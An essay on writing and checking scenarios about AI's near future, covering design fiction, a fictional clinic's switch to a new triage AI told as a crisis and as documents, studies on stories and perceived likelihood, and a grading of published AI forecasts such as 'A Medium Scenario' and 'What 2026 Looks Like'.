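Design fiction presents a future through objects that someone living in it might use, such as a catalogue, a manual or a receipt. Near Future Laboratory (2023) credits Julian Bleecker with pioneering the method. In *A Little Design Fiction on Brexit*, the same group took warnings that a no-deal Brexit would make fresh food scarcer and more expensive, and turned them into something people might come across in everyday life. It did this to help people discuss an abstract risk, "not as a prediction".

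A manual is useful because its warnings imply earlier accidents. Suppose a 2035 guide to a home-care robot includes instructions to remove loose rugs, keep a spare key with a neighbour, and not let the robot sign for medicines. A reader can infer a fall, a lockout and a lawsuit from these instructions. A catalogue is also useful because its writer has to specify who might buy each product and what they would pay.

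An invented product page can turn into an advertisement. Coulton and Lindley's *Vapourworlds and Design Fiction* contrasts design fictions with "vapourworlds", futures that companies present the way they announce products that never go on sale. To avoid writing an advertisement, a writer can include documents that a sales department would leave out. Nixon opens his book with one, a 1991 World Bank memo signed by Lawrence Summers that called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the poorest countries "impeccable". Summers later said the memo was ironic. Its calm tone makes it more disturbing than an angry description would be.

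### One clinic, written two ways

In March 2031, a fictional English clinic replaces the AI that decides how urgently each patient needs to be seen. The new system is cheaper and misses fewer urgent cases. But it accepts only typed answers, and 30 of the clinic's 200 daily requests come from people who prefer to phone. A receptionist now has to type for them, which takes eight minutes a call. Here is the first day of the change written as a crisis:

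> By half past eight five people were in the phone queue, and Dr Shah's urgent list was almost empty. She had told the manager this would happen. At ten to six, scrolling through the routine cases, she saw a name she knew. *Jean Holroyd, 81, leg pain, six days.* She rang. "It's gone hot," said Jean, "and it's up past the knee." Shah was in the car before she had her coat on. At nine that night, with Jean on a drip, she stood in the manager's doorway. "Switch it off now," she said.

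The scene is quick, and most readers will remember Jean. They learn that a delay can hurt someone and that Shah is a good doctor. They will probably conclude, wrongly, that the new AI is worse than the old one and that the manager should get rid of it. They can't learn from the scene why Jean's case looked routine, or that going back to the old system would put other patients at risk.

The same change can also be told through three documents. The first is a letter:

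> Dear Practice Manager,
>
> I rang on 3 March about my leg. With the old machine I could just talk. This time I waited 35 minutes, and then the young man had to type what I said while people called to him from the counter. I told him it was swollen and hot. Dr Shah says he put "leg pain". They gave me six days. If she hadn't rung me that evening I would have waited, and as it was I had two nights in hospital.
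>
> I don't blame him, he was very polite. Could somebody who isn't also doing the counter answer the phone?
>
> J. Holroyd (Mrs)

The second is the staff rota:

| Weekdays, 8 to 12 | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front desk | Callum | Callum | Callum |
| Phones | AI | Callum | Denise (overtime) |
| Nurse | Amira: check urgent list | Amira: check urgent list to 10, then diabetes clinic | Amira: check urgent list to 10, then diabetes clinic |

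The third is part of the budget:

| | 2030–31 | 2031–32 | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage software | £52,000 | £34,000 | New supplier. Missed 4 urgent cases in trial; current system missed 11 |
| Reception overtime | £2,000 | £20,000 | Phones |

The letter shows the reader that the AI received the wrong words, and the rota shows why, since Callum had two jobs in March. The rota also records a benefit that Jean doesn't know about, which is that the nurse has ten more hours a week for people with diabetes because the new system raises fewer false alarms. The budget shows why a sensible manager bought the system, and the manager can truthfully report that software costs are down by a third. But thirty calls of eight minutes take four hours a day, or 1,000 hours a year, and at £18 an hour the extra overtime costs exactly what the clinic saved on software.

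*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) offers a way to compare the two versions. Its case study considers whether readers can see what happened, why, and what followed, whether they see good outcomes as well as bad ones, and whether they reason about causes or only conclude that AI is good or dangerous. The crisis shows what happened and one consequence. The documents do better on the rest, and they lead to a different remedy, which is to keep the system and pay someone to answer the phone, as Jean asked.

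The documents have drawbacks too. They take more effort, and a busy reader may skip the budget, which contains the most important fact. Someone could also copy the letter and pass it off as real, so each document should be labelled as fiction. A good compromise would be to begin with Shah's phone call and follow it with the three documents. The reader would then have a reason to study the rota, because they would want to know what went wrong with Jean's case.

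### Whether a story makes a future seem likelier

A vivid story might mislead readers about how likely its future is. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a test on professional forecasters. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and break off relations with the United States. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The break was easier to imagine when the invasion supplied a cause for it.

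Later experiments give less reason to expect a large effect. The most direct is *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), in which Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave 1,654 American parents the same two climate futures for 2050, one good and one bad. Some parents read a factual report, some a letter from a stranger in 2050, and some a letter from their own future child. The letters made parents feel more for people living in 2050, but did not detectably change their support for climate policies or their donations. Letter readers also thought the good future less likely than report readers did, by 0.42 points out of 7 for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Estimates for the bad future barely differed between the groups.

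Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned the analysis of likelihood in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. The analysis also included only people who had opened both futures, which left 659 readers of the report but only 515 and 480 readers of the letters. The people who persisted with the letters may have differed from the report's readers to begin with. If the finding holds, a moving account of a good future might make people doubt that it will happen.

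Two other studies asked people to imagine an event in detail and found no effect on how risky it seemed. In *A Terrible Future*, people who imagined a specific terror attack on their own holiday judged the risk no higher than people who thought about the future in general terms. *I Can See Clearly Now* found the same for climate events. The kind of event did matter in that study, since people rated their personal risk from extreme temperatures well above their risk from floods.

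Stories seem to make a future feel close more reliably than they change attitudes to policy. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built a system that helps people write a short story about their own lives after a policy change. In one experiment, participants spent about six minutes on a story in which cuts to medical training meant a 14-month wait for a specialist. In the other, they wrote about a future in which hackers had disrupted satellites. Writing a story made the risk feel closer than reading someone else's story on the same topic, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on policy attitudes varied much more, from 0.16 standard deviations for science funding to 0.54 for satellites. In the first experiment, people who already knew the subject hardly changed their attitudes.

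Ashkinaze and colleagues did not measure how probable people thought the risk was, which is different from how close it felt. Their first comparison also changed more than the form, because the ready-made story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) notes that this problem is common in research on stories, where the characters, the order of events and the amount of detail often change together. It also cites a meta-analysis in which stories did affect beliefs and intentions, so the null results above are only part of the evidence.

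A scenario writer can apply these findings easily. The probability should be in a separate sentence outside the story, so that readers don't infer it from the story's details. The writer can also leave a gap for readers to fill, for instance by asking them to write down what the clinic's new system would have meant for their own mother. None of these experiments compared a dramatic AI future with a dull one, but the clinic example would be a convenient way to do so. Half of a group could read the crisis and the other half the documents. Everyone could then estimate how many clinics will have such a problem by 2031 and say what they would do about it.

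### Common faults

A boring scene can still be unrealistic, though writers who distrust drama sometimes assume otherwise. Life is full of surprises, and Rucker was right to want some in fiction. A page about a character making coffee in 2035 adds nothing unless the reader learns something from it, perhaps that the café has one human employee and charges extra for her service. If an ordinary detail doesn't reveal a cause, a price or a change in someone's habits, the author should cut it.

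Satire makes it easy to blame every harm on greedy managers and a stupid public, because this is funny and saves the author from working out how the harm came about. Prospect's *Can fiction take on climate change* (2019) calls Ian McEwan's climate novel *Solar* "toothless satire". An author can check for this fault by retelling each decision from the point of view of the person who made it. The clinic's manager chose a system that was cheaper and missed fewer urgent cases, and most readers would have done the same. A scenario that explains decisions only by the foolishness of the people who made them doesn't help sensible readers.

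The last fault is adding a catastrophe just to end the story, as *Slopworld 2035* does with its nuclear war. Chiang describes an alternative in his interview with Marcus, *Ted Chiang Explains the Disaster Novel We All Suddenly Live In*. In a traditional story of good against evil, the trouble passes and the world goes back to normal. In what he calls real science fiction, a discovery disrupts a familiar world and changes it forever. A story about an intermediate future can end in this second way without a disaster. It needs a last scene in which someone makes a choice that would have made no sense at the beginning.

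The clinic's story could end in 2034, when its contract is up for renewal and the supplier offers a version that patients can talk to. Denise, who now pays her rent with the overtime she earns answering the phones, is on the committee that will decide whether to accept the offer.

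## How to check a finished scenario

A story like the clinic's can hold a reader's attention and still describe a future that makes no sense. *A Medium Scenario*, by Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, is a good scenario to practise checking, because the first 18 months it covers have now passed. They wrote it in June 2025 as an alternative to *AI 2027*. It has an entry for nearly every season from 2025 to 2029 and then jumps to 2035. In it, AI takes over most jobs but never becomes superintelligent.

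### Five tests for a reviewer

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Could each stage turn out wrong? | Once the date has passed, readers still can't tell whether the event happened |
| Why doesn't change go faster, and why doesn't it stop? | Progress slows or continues only because the plot needs it to |
| Do capability, adoption, money and institutions move at compatible speeds? | One of them depends on something that another has not reached yet |
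| Who gains and who loses? | Everyone gains, everyone loses, or the same group always wins |
| Which early signs would tell this future from its rivals? | The same signs would appear in the rival futures |

To pass the first test, a claim needs a date and something to count. "AI transforms hospitals in the early 2030s" is too vague to be proved wrong, but readers could check whether "by the end of 2030, AI helps to read every mammogram in these twelve hospitals." Even careful writers can define their terms inconsistently. The Centre for Future Generations set a clear threshold for automated AI research, requiring AI to speed up the whole process at least threefold, but it defined a narrow American lead over China as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another.

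For the second test, a reviewer should look for a definite cause that keeps AI from advancing faster and another that keeps change from stopping. In *A Medium Scenario*, very high intelligence needs more computing power than anyone has, but agents keep getting more reliable and can work for longer. The story passes, although its claim about computing power may be false.

The third test is easiest with a grid that has a column for each year and a row each for capability, adoption, money and institutions. The reviewer reads down each column and looks for a mismatch. This story has at least three:

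- In summer 2026, AI agents still can't do a whole job. By fall, hiring for knowledge work has fallen by more than two thirds, but the first agent that can replace a worker arrives only in spring 2027. Employers might stop hiring in anticipation, but the authors don't say so.
- When unemployment reaches 6%, the authors think the problem is still too small for politicians to act on. In February 2008, Congress approved tax rebates for most households when unemployment was only about 5%.
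- In 2029 the government starts paying every adult $1,000 a month. For about 265 million adults this costs $3.2 trillion a year, roughly six times what the federal corporate tax raised in 2024. The story pays for it with higher taxes on companies and capital gains, with exemptions for AI companies, and by printing money. It never mentions inflation.

The story does better on gainers and losers. Young office workers lose first, while plumbers and other tradespeople gain. Then so many people train for the trades that wages there are bound to fall. A reviewer can list the groups in a story and mark each one as better or worse off at every date. If a group's mark never changes in ten years, the author has probably stopped thinking about it.

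Early signs are useful only if they are more likely in one future than in another. Companies might hire fewer junior programmers because AI is replacing them or because the economy is weak, so a fall in hiring is weak evidence about which future is coming. Suppose a reviewer assigns a 50% probability to a future where people keep doing most AI research and 50% to one where AI takes it over. The reviewer thinks AI has a 20% chance of leading a quarter of one company's research by 2026 in the first future and an 80% chance in the second. If AI does reach that level by 2026, the first future's probability falls from 50% to 20%. Authors should choose such signs before they know the result. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Aschenbrenner's essay, specifies in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

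### Why detail makes a story less likely

A story that passes all five tests may still be very unlikely. Adding details can make it more convincing but can't make it more probable (the conjunction problem). If a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

For AI, 90% per step is generous. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review that grades its own forecasts for the following year, counts 33 of 69 as fully right, or 48%. If ten independent steps each had a 48% chance, all ten would happen less than once in a thousand tries. Those forecasts may have been bolder than a typical step in a scenario, though, so the chance per step in most scenarios is probably between 48% and 90%.

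The steps in a good story are rarely independent, because earlier events cause later ones. The author should therefore estimate each step's chance assuming the earlier steps have happened. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each would have about a 35% chance of all happening. If the steps nearly always happen together, the whole story could be almost 90% likely, but if some of them make others harder, it could be much less likely than 35%.

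Even professionals make this mistake. In the experiment on diplomatic relations described earlier, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. The average estimate was 0.14% for a break in relations alone and 0.47%, more than three times as much, for a break together with an invasion of Poland.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but were "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also warned that people favor an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a hospital's successful introduction of AI makes a single clear story, but it could fail because of a lawsuit, a bankrupt supplier, a strike or a data leak, none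 of them likely alone.

None of this is a flaw in a scenario offered as an illustration, since nobody expects the exact story to come true. The reviewer should find the steps its lesson depends on. If a warning about jobless graduates depends on only three of the ten steps, and each is 90% likely, the warning has about a 73% chance of being relevant (0.9³).

A story presented as an illustration can still contain forecasts, and readers should judge those claims as forecasts. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues say they were not trying to predict the future exactly and would surely get details wrong, but they also call it "nearly certain" that AI will have at least the large effects they describe within five to ten years. Authors can't fairly take credit for the details that come true while excusing the others as illustrations.

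### *A Medium Scenario* after 18 months

A scenario can be wrong about pace or about mechanism. If the pace is wrong, the predicted cause works but takes more or less time than the author thought. For example, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. At that speed, a year of the story takes about 18 months. If the mechanism is wrong, the cause doesn't work as the author described, so changing the dates doesn't fix the scenario.

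| Claim | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude model scores just over 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of visual puzzles | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 38% that month, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50% in December |
| An OpenAI model scores 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | Late fall 2025 | In November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with them |
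| OpenAI launches a social app full of AI-made content | Winter 2025–26 | It launched the Sora video app on September 30, 2025 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 | Summer 2026 | People were using GPT-6 by the fall |
| American unemployment reaches 6% | Winter 2026–27 | It was 4.0% in November 2026 |
| AI research resists significant automation | Spring 2027 | By August 2026, AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development |

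The first four claims are impressive. Both claims about test scores had the wrong company but were right to within weeks about when the score would be reached. The second claim is right only if the model could use tools, which shows why precise wording matters.

The app arrived a little early and, according to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), reached third place on Apple's App Store within 48 hours. In the story, such apps become steadily more addictive as they learn from their users, and by May 2026 nearly one in six teenagers uses one. We can't tell from a chart position after two days whether that is happening.

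The unemployment forecast is not due until the end of February, but unemployment would need an extraordinary rise over the winter for it to come true. The rate was 4.2% just before publication and 4% in November, so it has moved slightly in the wrong direction. The low rate hides some weakness. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell in November because people left the labor force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Even if that million counted as unemployed, the rate would be only about 4.6%. Economists disagree about what the jobs report means, and one whom Rainey quotes called it "awesomely strong".

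The mechanism behind the forecast may be partly right. In the story, most companies avoid mass layoffs and instead stop hiring office workers. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) covers a report that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report attributes the gap to people never being hired and names AI as a possible cause. But the story has hiring down by two-thirds by now, a much larger fall that would probably open a gap of that size within months. Unemployment is also a poor measure for the forecast, because it doesn't count people who give up looking for work. The number of new hires in office jobs would have tested the idea better.

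The claim about AI research is a more serious error, because the whole story depends on it. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues expected the best models in spring 2027 to be about as intelligent as an ordinary smart person, with roughly 4% of people still ahead of them. In their scenario, automating part of AI research becomes barely economical only in the winter of 2027–28. But in 2026 AI proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and it already does a good deal of the research at one leading company. The forecast may still be right about the most open-ended research, where agents' papers have been weak.

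The story also gets the order of events wrong. In it, office workers lose their jobs first and AI researchers are among the last to feel much effect. So far, AI has changed AI research a great deal and has hardly affected the unemployment rate. An error of pace would change the dates of events but not their order, so the reversed order is a good sign that the mechanism is wrong too. A writer who wants to keep this future could use its social detail but would need something other than a limit on intelligence to prevent superintelligence, such as a treaty or a shortage of chips.

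### Five years of *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) one year at a time. He started with a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued in the same way. He objected that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, while real events don't unfold toward a chosen one. His method also handles linked steps correctly, because he judged each year in light of the years before it.

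*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the scenario's first three years. Its printed totals for partly right predictions and for wrong predictions are each one too low, so the totals below are the sums of its yearly figures.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
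| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

This is a strong record for an essay written more than a year before ChatGPT. The reviewer also scored each prediction's difficulty, from 1 for things already widely known to 5 for things no trend pointed to. This is useful because "the hype is building" is much easier to get right than a training budget. Every wrong prediction had a difficulty of at least 3. But the grading took only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the reviewer changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. A better review would use two graders with no connection to the author.

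The reviewer thought the technical predictions were generally more accurate than the social ones. Kokotajlo mostly agreed when he went through the essay with Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. His hits and misses include all four combinations of date and mechanism:

| | Mechanism right | Mechanism wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Date right** | In 2023, AI earns enough to repay its training costs within about a year | Useful agents arrive in 2025, but companies trained them on mathematics, programming and web research instead of games |
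| **Date wrong** | The United States restricts chip exports to China, but in 2022 and not 2024 | AI propaganda splits Americans into groups with separate internets |

The agents are the most instructive case. Kokotajlo had imagined that companies would train language models on games such as Diplomacy, and that people would play video games with their AI assistants. He told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math", because processing video is expensive and the feature would bring in little money. A reviewer would have missed this error by checking only the date, but might have caught it with a row for money in the grid.

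Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists Diplomacy among the essay's errors of pace, since AI beat human players in 2022, not in 2025 as the essay predicted. Kokotajlo qualifies this error by noting that the AI's opponents didn't know they were playing against a machine, and that its developers feared people who knew would find ways to trick it.

Kokotajlo's biggest error about society concerned propaganda. He assumed that technology companies would keep increasing their moderation of political speech and that their opponents would build their own networks. Instead, many companies moderated less, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Kokotajlo still thinks AI propaganda may have had a large effect that nobody can measure. If so, the prediction was too vague to test, which is also a fault.

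He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but most of the factories were late and the shortage got worse. But he underestimated how quickly chatbots would spread. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to them in 2026, and more than a billion do.

Year-by-year writing works well when each year's technology grows out of the previous year's. Kokotajlo could work forward from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves before answering, then to teams of agents. The method also led him to questions that few people were asking, such as what chatbots would say about their own feelings. The method works less well for things that depend on a few powerful people, on what is fashionable in an industry, or on how long construction takes.

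Kokotajlo's record is some reason to take *AI 2027* seriously, but a reviewer should count technological changes as well as years. His earlier essay covered five years and three such changes, most of which continued existing trends. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more changes, including AI that improves itself, and Kokotajlo accepts that this makes prediction harder.

The length of a scenario's time steps may also affect its pace. A writer who has to fill an entry for every season needs news each time, so social changes may come too quickly. In *A Medium Scenario*, for example, the AI-made social app launches in winter 2025–26, and by summer 2026 most other personalised social media also generates content for each user. A reviewer can ask the author to outline the same story in two-year steps. If the same events then take much longer, the author chose the dates to fill the entries and should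 work out how long each change would take.
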